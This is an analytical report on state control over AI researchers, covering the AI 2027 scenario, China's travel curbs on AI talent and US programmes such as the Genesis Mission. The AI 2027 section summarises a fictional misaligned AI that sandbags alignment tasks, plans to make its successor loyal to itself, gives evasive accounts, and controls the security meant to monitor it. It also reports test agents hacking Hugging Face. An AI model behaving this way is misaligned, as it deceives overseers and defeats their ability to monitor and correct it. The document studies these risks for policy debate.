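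Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, contrasts the Manhattan Project, for which the state brought together the main people and money, with AI, where the leading researchers, intellectual property and investment are already in private companies competing for customers. A government project would therefore change the terms of jobs that AI researchers already have, whereas most of the Los Alamos scientists knew before they moved that they were joining secret war work.

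Another objection is that a country with the second-best AI models would still have most of the benefits. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI increases by degrees, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world.

Aschenbrenner replies that this will stop being true. He expects AI to automate AI research and compress many years of progress into one, after which a lead of a few months could make the other side's weapons obsolete. He notes that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, but governments still treated it as a weapon first. The two sides therefore disagree about how suddenly AI will improve, which comparisons with 1942 can't settle. If AI Frontiers is right, there is much less reason for a crash programme, and much less reason to fear, as Katzke and Futerman do, that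 a rival would start a war to stop it.

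## AI 2027: a scenario of government control over one AI company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month what might happen to one American AI company if AI improved as suddenly as Aschenbrenner expects. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published the scenario in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company when he left in 2024. His co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it livelier.

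AI 2027 is a forecast told as fiction. Its authors wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started again several times after reaching the end. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because from 2027 AI speeds up AI research in the story and past trends become a poor guide. Almost all the restrictions on American researchers come in 2027, in the part the authors are less confident about.

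### Who knows about each model

OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, is a few months ahead of its competitors. It builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each one to help develop the next. In January 2027 its safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, could probably break into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, which also suits its plan to use the model for its own research.

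Only a small group, which AI 2027 calls the silo, knows everything Agent-2 can do. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland put its size at 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials. Of the staff, 140 work on making the models more capable and only 10 work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The silo also contains several spies for China, often people Beijing has coerced through relatives at home, so the Chinese government knows more about Agent-2 than Congress does.

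AI safety researchers had long worried that a company would use AI to speed up its research in private, faster than anyone could check the results. OpenBrain cites that same danger as a reason to keep the public uninformed. It has also promised to show its models to the British government's AI testing institute before deploying them, but it counts only outside use as deployment, so it tells the institute nothing about models it uses only internally.

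In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February. The attackers use an employee's credentials to take over about 25 servers, each of which leaks about 4 per cent of the model's weights. The theft takes less than two hours. From then on, the government can cite an actual theft whenever it wants more control over the staff.

| Date in the story | What changes for the staff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Only the silo knows what Agent-2 can do | The model could survive and copy itself outside the company |
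| February 2027 | Military and intelligence personnel join the security team | China has stolen Agent-2 |
| May 2027 | Everyone working on the models needs a security clearance within two months | Employees could pass on research secrets in conversation |
| August 2027 | The government wiretaps employees | Officials fear that a six-month lead could decide a war |
| October 2027 | Officials join company leaders on a committee that oversees OpenBrain | Someone has leaked a warning about Agent-4 |

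### Clearances and dismissals

The clearance rule in May addresses a real risk that employees will leak ideas in conversation. By then OpenBrain has made its weights much harder to steal, but its employees still go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies. Some of the company's best ideas are simple enough to explain over dinner. Researchers told Harris and Harris that this is also true of ideas at real laboratories.

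Most employees get their clearances quickly. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some of the others, including some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people who sympathise with concerns about AI safety. It removes this last group because it fears they might become whistleblowers, though nothing in the story suggests that they would help China. The company uses a rule meant to stop spies against people who might embarrass it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance to punish him for unwelcome advice.

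The rule also misses a spy who is not a Chinese national and keeps sending secrets to Beijing. The wiretaps catch the spy in August, but by then China has the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Premise 3 of the secrecy argument, that the restrictions would keep the knowledge from the rival, is therefore false for most of the story. The February theft is a good reason to vet people whose credentials open the servers, but it doesn't justify dismissing a colleague who worries about safety.

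OpenBrain can do without the dismissed staff because Agent-3 already does most of its coding. By contrast, Bobynin, in Solzhenitsyn's novel, could be rude to a minister because the state needed him, and the army gave way to the scientists at Los Alamos for the same reason. By June 2027 most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. The best of them work longer and longer hours, in shifts around the clock, because they know these are the last months in which their labour will matter. If AI automates research in this way, researchers who want to set conditions on their work will have to do so before it happens.

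### The guarded site in China

In the scenario, the Chinese programme brings researchers together earlier and more completely than the American one. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by a company called DeepCent. The state builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure offices and homes where the researchers will eventually move.

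In AI 2027, China starts its programme before any American attack, because it is behind in AI. It has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and is roughly six months behind OpenBrain, so its leaders want to pool the country's resources. The programme's site later proves useful for security as well. The American president orders cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2, but they do little immediate damage, partly because DeepCent has cut its outside connections and divided its staff into silos.

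AI 2027 does not describe how any Chinese researcher feels about moving to a power plant, whether anyone refuses, or what would happen if they did. It shows the American programme through memos, protests and a leak, and the Chinese one mostly as a share of computing power. This may reflect what five writers in the United States could find out, but it makes the Chinese programme look more united than any real group of researchers is likely to be. Real Chinese restrictions, such as the limits on travel by some AI researchers since 2025, are milder than relocation to a single site.

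### Ten people who can notice

By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing OpenBrain's research, and Agent-4 is misaligned. During training, OpenBrain rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks but could check its honesty in only a few areas. Agent-4 plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies unexpectedly get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Tools that roughly detect what a model is thinking about also show that it often thinks about deception and taking control, sometimes during unrelated work. Each result could be a false alarm, but the alignment researchers write a memo arguing that the results together are serious. They ask the company to stop using Agent-4 until they know more.

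Secrecy has made the safety researchers' job harder. Only about ten of them are in the silo, and the clearance process has removed colleagues who might have supported them. Outside scientists cannot test the model because they do not know it exists. OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of its computer security, because the company fears Chinese spies and Agent-4 is better at hacking than any person. This gives the misaligned AI control over much of the system that should be monitoring it.

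Secrecy is only part of the explanation. The ten researchers notice the problem and tell the right people. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so they don't want to pause. A larger team might have found better evidence sooner, but it would still have had to persuade the same leaders.

### The leak and the vote

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, even though OpenBrain had dismissed its safety sympathisers to prevent such a leak. The public learns that Agent-4 exists, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign allies discover that they have been seeing obsolete models. Chinese and Russian propaganda accounts help to spread the anger. *AI 2027* never identifies the whistleblower or describes what happens to them.

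The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs down after intense protests by employees. This is the only time in the story that the staff as a group change a decision. The chief executive then feigns neutrality while proposing a plan that lets the work continue at almost full speed.

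The researchers who wrote the memo can brief the committee but have no vote. Other staff and executives tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The committee splits six to four, and AI 2027 does not say how any member voted. The scenario then has two endings, one where the six want to continue and one where they want to slow down.

If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. The alignment researchers send more urgent memos, which the company ignores. By November, Agent-5 is working on its own behalf, DeepCent is three months behind, and China is offering major concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" A small lead was a reason to continue in October, and a larger one is a reason to continue in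 November, so no size of lead would have persuaded these leaders to stop. In 2030, AI systems descended from Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart kill almost everyone.

### Letting in outside researchers

If the committee slows down, OpenBrain quickly vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. This gives it about five times as much expertise and makes groupthink less likely. (In the other ending, no outside researchers join.) The enlarged team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about their earlier research. At first the copies all claim the work is too complicated for people to follow, but the researchers know the subject well enough to ask detailed questions, and the copies give contradictory answers. OpenBrain then has the evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

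The outsiders in *AI 2027* go through vetting, which makes this the scenario's most useful part for anyone designing a secret programme. OpenBrain could have admitted its critics and still kept spies out. The people it needed were available all along, and it could admit them within weeks once it wanted to. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* explains why it needs them. AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the coding, but people have to read the reports and argue with one another, because the plan assumes that they can't fully trust the AI.

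The comparison can't prove that outsiders would make that much difference in reality. OpenBrain also cuts off the memory shared by Agent-4's copies, which might otherwise have agreed on a better story. More importantly, the authors chose to make the outsiders succeed. They wrote this ending second and were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

Urgency remains in the better ending. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, so the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The Oversight Committee grows to include more executives and officials, but still no researchers from the alignment team. In April 2028, some researchers beg for more time before the company relies on a superintelligent model that they can no longer check themselves. OpenBrain refuses because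 DeepCent is close behind. The model turns out to be safe, but the company goes ahead for the same reason that leads to disaster in the other ending.

### The criticism that the story feeds the race

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in April 2025 that AI 2027 made frightening outcomes more likely by presenting them as unavoidable and obscuring the points at which people could act. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued the next month that stories like this amount to marketing for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by convincing people that AGI is near.

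The online edition of *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) anticipates an objection like Huang's. It describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and states that its aim is accuracy. Its notes deny that it is meant as a self-fulfilling prophecy and express the hope that none of it happens. *AI 2027* favours slowing down over racing but rejects many of the choices in both endings.

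The text partly supports them. China wants an arms control treaty by August 2027, but American officials reject it because they would rather extend their lead, so the race is the characters' choice. OpenBrain also misleads the government and helps to cause human extinction, which would be an odd way to advertise an AI company. But Marcus is right that the premise flatters the industry. The story depends on a company like OpenBrain being about to build the most powerful technology in history. An investor can accept that premise, and an official can accept the claim that China is two months behind, without accepting the warning.

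Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that JD Vance, the US vice president, is one official who read *AI 2027*, which he mentioned in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. OpenBrain's leaders give much the same reason in the scenario. The interview doesn't show that the scenario gave Vance this worry, which was common in Washington long before, but reading it evidently hadn't removed the worry.

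In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors on AI 2027 proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, with more openness from the laboratories and with power spread across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that this plan is a proposal and not a prediction. It is close to the opposite of the scenario, in which OpenBrain ends up with most of its competitors' computing power and tells outsiders as little as it can.

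### The story and events up to late 2026

In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the numerical ones had been very roughly 65 per cent as fast as forecast, while most of the others were on schedule. In July 2025 they had already postponed their estimated date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by about a year and a half. They also point out that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates were later.

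State involvement in AI has in some ways come sooner or gone further than in the scenario. OpenBrain's military contract begins in late 2026, but several real AI companies had Defense Department contracts by July 2025. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also has no equivalent in the scenario, where officials mainly worry about theft. Vetting of staff at American AI companies has increased too, although no company has a clearance rule like OpenBrain's that covers all of its staff. The theft cases that have reached the courts involve documents and a recording device, not the weights of a leading model.

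The assumption of a single dominant company has held up less well. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and imagines OpenBrain with two American rivals only a month behind. A government would find control much harder in that situation, because it could not learn what it needed from one silo or slow the field by winning one vote. Domestic competition would also give each company a reason to hurry, even if China were years behind.

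Real researchers have also spoken more openly than OpenBrain's. In the story, the public learns of the warning through an anonymous leak, whereas the AI company employees who appealed to the US government in July 2026 did so in a public statement. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), no company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals. OpenBrain's leaders conclude from this that they must keep going, while those employees conclude that the same rules should bind everyone at once. Some senior people agree with the employees, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that racing "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped what is at stake, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

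The nearest real parallel to Agent-4 is an incident that preceded that month's warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. Hugging Face could detect it without being given access to those tests because the agents had attacked its own systems.

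## China's travel controls on AI researchers, 2025–2026

Since 2025, the Chinese government has made it harder for some AI researchers and executives to leave the country. The restrictions began with advice not to visit the United States. By September 2026, according to press reports, the spouses and children of some executives needed permission to go abroad. No known measure is as severe as the one in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which the Chinese government builds secure housing for its best AI researchers beside a nuclear power plant.

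The government has published its rules on exit bans but nothing about a separate list of people who must ask permission before they travel. Almost everything known about that list comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### From advice to permission

Around the start of March 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, the reported worries were data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. The *Journal* also reported a fear that the United States might detain Chinese executives and use them as bargaining chips, as Beijing believed had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada in 2018.

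The same month, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some staff at the AI company DeepSeek could no longer travel freely and that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. It is unclear how much of this was the government's idea. DeepSeek had become famous two months earlier, and an employer in that position has its own reasons to keep staff away from foreign recruiters.

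The controls became stricter in 2026. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May, said that selected people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including founders, researchers and executives, now needed official approval before any trip abroad. Some engineers had already been required to report their travel plans, but they did not always need approval. Bloomberg's sources could not say how many people the new restrictions covered or how senior someone had to be to fall under them.

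In September, Bloomberg reported that the requirement had grown to cover close relatives of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Two people said government departments had already told several of those affected, according to the report, which The Business Times carried as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. It was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list. The sources expected officials to add more names over time.

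Bloomberg faxed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about both reports and got no reply. The lack of a reply means little, because the ministry may not have been the right one to ask. MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) attributed the measures to the Exit-Entry Administration, which is part of the Ministry of Public Security. The MLex article gives some support to Bloomberg's account, although the two outlets may have shared sources. The approval requirement very probably exists, but nobody outside the government can say how many people it covers.

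### The Manus founders

The best-documented case involves Manus, a company whose AI agent carries out tasks with little human help. Its founders started it in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. The American company Meta announced in December that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began an inquiry the next month. By then, Meta was absorbing about 100 Manus employees into its Singapore operation, according to the South Korean journalist 이 in *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’*.

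In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, called two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays the *Financial Times* report that officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* adds that the *Financial Times* had three sources for the meeting and two for the travel bar, which was to last while the review continued. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman told a reporter he was unaware of the matter.

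On 27 April the planning agency publicly announced that China's investment security reviewers had prohibited the purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban. Diário de Notícias' *China vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* reported that Xiao had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reported that Manus had announced on 1 September that it was independent again.

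This sequence makes the travel bar look more like a way to enforce the order than a way to keep a secret. Meta had owned Manus for about three months when the founders lost the right to leave, and their engineers were already working for it in Singapore, so Meta had had time to learn whatever Manus knew. A regulator can have good reason to keep people within reach while it investigates them, and courts in many countries take away defendants' passports. But the reported plan to let the founders go came nearly four months after the decision against the sale, when their companies had nearly completed the separation. Other founders could conclude that living in Singapore offers little protection if they accept an invitation to Beijing.

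### What the published rules allow

Two sets of rules that took effect after the Manus order gave officials stronger legal authority. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the first on 1 June, effective 1 July. Xie, Huang and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe it as the first systematic administrative regulation of Chinese investment abroad. For technology whose export China prohibits, it restricts "dispatching technical personnel across borders", as well as foreign postings, training and technical guidance, according to a translation quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Because these limits cover the transfer of technology through staff, they would affect a company that moved its engineers abroad before a sale, but not an engineer's holiday travel.

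The second set, published on 31 July and in force from 15 September, deals with leaving the country in general. It has 19 articles. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives an English translation, in which Article 4 lists the grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving:

| Ground | Who may decide | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Police detained the person for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
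| Illegal or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or, after checks by diplomats or others, the person's home province | Six months to three years after the person's return |
| Breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | No limit stated |

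For AI researchers, the most worrying ground for an exit ban is breaking the technology rules. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that this is the only ground without a time limit. It requires an actual breach, and Song and Guan, also lawyers at Han Kun, conclude that officials may not use it to stop people leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. But the breach need not have done any damage, as long as it "may endanger" security.

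Researchers can also break such rules without carrying anything across a border. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation might count as transferring controlled technology. On 16 October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled technology, including the weights and source code of certain large models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the criteria include having at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or ranking in the world's top ten. Published research and open-source technology would be exempt. If the proposal becomes law, a researcher who explains an unpublished training method to a colleague in London could be at greater risk of losing the right to travel.

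Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for it and of how to seek redress, unless notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. This exception could easily cover most AI cases, and a researcher who receives no notice may not know there is a ban to contest. Someone who did receive notice could use China's general procedure for contesting a ministry's decision, which starts with an application to the same ministry. After that, the person can sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling.

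Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, notes that on one reading of the new rules, a person might learn of a ban only at the airport. Hong Kong Free Press' *China steps up use of exit bans under Xi Jinping* (2023) reported that under earlier rules, many people discovered their bans at the border and often found them impossible to appeal, according to the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The group estimated, without official figures, that tens of thousands of Chinese citizens were under exit bans at any one time.

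How officials will use the new power is still unknown. Hamamoto, whose company sells export-control software, searched up to 6 November and found no detailed implementing rules or reported cases. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how far the rules reach only from actual cases. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports his remarks and those of another Singapore academic, Dylan Loh, who thought the rules would "send a message" about leaks. The power may deter people even if officials never use it.

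### Why the approval list is different

China's main exit and entry law is a more likely legal basis for the travel controls reported in May than the September rules. Since 2013, it has let State Council departments stop any citizen from leaving who might endanger national security and interests, with no need to show a breach. Article 4 of the September rules applies to people who have broken a rule, whereas the people on the approval list have reportedly done nothing wrong. The new rules add detail and a duty to give notice, but they leave the broader power in place.

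Approval might also work through employers. Song and Guan distinguish an organisation's own procedures, such as holding passports or approving leave, from a formal ban that border officers enforce. If the list depends on employers, a researcher who ignored it might be able to leave the country but lose their job. If the Exit-Entry Administration runs the list, as MLex's report implies, officers could stop the researcher at passport control. The government has published no text on which arrangement applies.

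The position of relatives is even less clear, because Article 4 does not mention them. According to Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders*, the government published a human rights plan in June that promised to "prevent and rectify" unlawful limits on the movement of close relatives of people involved in crimes. As Amnesty describes it, that promise would not help the family of an executive who is not accused of a crime.

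The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but has not ratified, lets states limit the right to leave a country to protect national security, but only if the limits are set out in law and necessary for that purpose. A published export-control rule might pass that test if officials applied it carefully, but an unpublished list with no known criteria would be very unlikely to.

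### Official reasons and outside pressures

The stated purpose of the published rules is to safeguard "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". Officials presented them largely as a measure for travellers. An official statement quoted in *New rules to cut overseas travel risks* (Yang, 2026) linked the rules to China's growing openness and new problems in cross-border travel. At a press briefing, officials stressed the safety of Chinese tourists, the entry of foreigners and the regulation of visa agents.

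The commerce ministry came closer to justifying controls on AI knowledge in October, when it defended the draft export list. It said it wanted to ensure "the safety and controllability" of the technology and keep AI under human control. It cited the danger of criminals or other non-state groups using AI to attack infrastructure, and said the proposal was not aimed at any country.

These are reasons to control powerful models, whoever owns them. They are harder to reconcile with the exemption for open-source technology, since a hostile group can download an open model and use it freely. The exemption makes more sense if the government also wants Chinese models to win customers abroad while the most valuable unpublished methods stay at home. The phrase "development interests" is broad enough to include this commercial and strategic aim.

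The secrecy argument for the travel list is fairly weak. Premise 2 requires the rival to lack the knowledge, but American companies still had the strongest models in 2026, and Chinese companies published the weights of many of theirs. Most of what remains secret is know-how, such as which training methods failed. Premise 3 requires the restriction to keep that know-how from the rival, but a researcher who can't fly to San Francisco can still explain an idea on a video call. A travel rule therefore does little to prevent deliberate leaks, though it does make it much harder for researchers to take jobs abroad. The controls make more sense as a way to retain people than to protect information.

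Chinese officials have grounds to worry about losing people. Bloomberg reported that this worry grew after the Manus sale, though its sources did not say that the sale had caused the travel controls. American policy had helped bring about the sale. *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* (Mandal, 2026) explains that since January 2025, US Treasury rules have prohibited some American investments in advanced Chinese AI and required investors to report others. This gave founders who wanted American money a reason to leave China. American limits on chip exports, in force since 2022, gave Chinese companies a further reason to look for computing power in South-East Asia. Beijing then treated the departures as a security problem, while American companies and officials were vetting foreign staff because they feared losses to China.

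### From a person's post to a person's importance

China's older travel controls covered nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, and also affected their families. State companies often keep their senior managers' passports. Nuclear scientists faced demands that went well beyond travel controls. In 1958 the physicist Deng Jiaxian told his wife that he was going away to work and could not say where or on what. He spent most of the next 28 years working on China's nuclear weapons, and his name stayed secret for nearly all that time.

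Earlier travel controls usually came with particular jobs. A physicist who joined the weapons programme or a manager who rose to the top of a state oil company could expect them, although in Deng's day it was hardly possible to refuse the job. An engineer who chose a private employer such as Alibaba had less reason to expect them. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials now add people to the list based on how important they judge each person to be to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

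Deciding individually which researchers to restrict has some advantages. A rule based on rank would restrict managers who know nothing useful and miss a junior researcher who has found a better way to train a model. When an idea is simple enough to pass on in conversation, the risk comes from the particular people who know it. Individual selection can also affect fewer people than a rule that covers a whole laboratory.

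But this leaves researchers few ways to plan around the restriction. They cannot look up which jobs carry it, and they cannot dispute the criteria because none are published. Resigning may not end it, because they keep their knowledge. Since good work makes a researcher important enough to restrict, ambitious students have a reason to leave China before they produce any. Unlike Americans asked to sign Standard Form 312, people on the list get no terms they can read and refuse beforehand.

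Hamamoto contrasts the Chinese approach with American and Japanese export rules, which can treat telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export but do not stop the person who knows it from leaving. But in 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, over alleged communist ties. When he tried to go home, officials kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955 and led China's missile programme. The delay may have slowed China's progress, but by treating him as a suspect the United States lost a scientist who had applied for citizenship in 1949.

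### Are people leaving earlier?

Bloomberg suggested in May that the controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and would push engineers with international ambitions to go abroad earlier in their careers. By December there was some evidence for the second effect. *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, an *Economist* article published in the Hindustan Times, reported that founders were still moving to Singapore, only more discreetly. Some arrived with little more than an idea and gave up state grants available to them in China. Several recent arrivals, one of whom called China "suffocating", said they would not go back and mentioned the reported restrictions on relatives.

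The article also gives other reasons for moving. The managers of one Singapore company thought it would be worth ten to fifteen times as much in America as in China. Chinese AI companies were fighting a price war, and shares in two leading developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, had fallen by 91 and 85 per cent from their highs that year. A reporter in Singapore also meets people who left China but misses those whom the controls kept there. Some prominent companies, however, had moved their holding companies from places like the Cayman Islands to the mainland, presumably to please the authorities. The controls seem to have added to the reasons for leaving, but nobody has measured by how much.

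A study by the think-tank Carnegie China, cited in the article, followed 10,280 researchers with work accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Singapore was the fifth most common place for top Chinese researchers to do postgraduate study, after China itself, America, South Korea and Britain. This confirms that Singapore is a well-used route out of China, and many who study there stay to work. The study can't show whether the 2026 controls have changed the numbers, because students who leave early to avoid being listed later would take years to appear in such data.

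The controls could also discourage researchers from coming back. In his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the Oxford doctoral researcher Alexander Yen gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, who left a Los Angeles university for Beijing in 2020. China offered him a generously funded institute. In America his ideas had become marginal and his identity had drawn suspicion, and China benefited from that suspicion. A researcher weighing the same move today has to consider that leaving again may be hard. Yen urges Western governments not to copy China, though he would let them ask for repayment or a cooling-off period when public money paid for a researcher's training.

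There is less evidence about international collaboration. Hamamoto advises foreign companies with engineers in China to plan for the possibility that a trip may be cancelled at short notice. Song and Guan recommend keeping written records and, before employees travel, setting clear limits on what they may discuss. Cautious employers may well go further than the law requires and send fewer people to conferences, but no figures yet show a drop.

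Chinese companies have meanwhile been offering researchers more money to stay. The South Korean journalist 이 reports that DeepSeek lost researchers to its domestic rivals ByteDance and Tencent. In June, DeepSeek raised outside investment for the first time, partly because it needed a market value for its employees' share options. ByteDance, after losing people to rivals, began offering shares tied to the performance of its AI business. Better pay can keep an engineer from joining a competitor, but it would not have stopped the sale of Manus, whose founders had already accepted Meta's offer.

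## The United States, 2025–2026: national programmes, unpublished rules and staff vetting

The United States has no known equivalent of China's travel list. American officials mostly attach conditions to the use of computers, models and buildings. A researcher who refuses these conditions may lose access but can still travel. The government has published some of the conditions and withheld others, and AI companies have written many of the rest.

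### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), to speed up scientific research with AI. The order puts the Department of Energy, which owns Los Alamos and 16 other national laboratories, in charge and requires it to build a platform that joins its supercomputers to federal scientific data and automated laboratories. Researchers will use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

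Trump justifies the programme by citing a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order asserts premise 5 of the urgency argument but names no rival and no date by which one might win, so no one can check the premise. A White House press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), compares the programme to the Apollo moon landings instead. The difference matters for scientists because Apollo's engineers, unlike the Manhattan Project's, worked largely in public.

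Chris Wright, the energy secretary, used both comparisons. ExecutiveGov quotes him as saying that the nation's brightest minds had "answered the call" before and that the United States was "calling on them once again". The order itself obliges no scientist to answer. Its conditions apply to people outside government who want to use the platform or work with it, and the energy secretary must write most of them:

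| Subject | What the order requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users and collaborators | What the vetting examines, and how someone could contest a refusal |
| Access | Strict, uniform rules for data and cybersecurity, including compliance with classification and export controls | Which datasets and models carry which restrictions |
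| Intellectual property | Clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments | Who owns a given discovery |

The item in the last row could affect what researchers may tell their colleagues. If a university chemist uses a company's model on public data and finds a new material, a partnership agreement might make the method a trade secret. But the order also requires the energy secretary to list publications among the programme's achievements each year, so much of the work is evidently meant to be published, which is very different from Los Alamos.

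The urgency is also hard to reconcile with the funding. Scientific American noted that the order set no budget and came while federal agencies were making large cuts to research grants. Critics such as the physicist Angela Collier have since complained that scientists got only six weeks to write proposals, with little guidance, and that the programme asks them for data products that companies can use privately. A researcher who has lost an ordinary grant may not feel very free to refuse this programme's conditions.

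### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not imply a plan to build AI far more capable than people. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

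The Force is a task force for coordinating policy, as Financial Express explains, and not a laboratory. It has 120 days, until about the end of January 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do. It will also look at how the government learns of AI incidents such as hacks, and recommend improvements that need no new law.

No state-run American project to build a leading general-purpose model was publicly known by November 2026. The Genesis Mission trains models for science, and private companies still made the strongest general models. A congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, but there was no public record of its creation. Outsiders can't rule out a secret one, but it would need huge data centres and many well-known researchers, whose colleagues would probably notice them leaving. Soviet physicists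 noticed a similar absence during the Second World War, when American names vanished from the journals.

The day before his appointment, Clayton justified hurrying by telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He argued that coming second would increase both "identified and unidentified risks", particularly from adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them.

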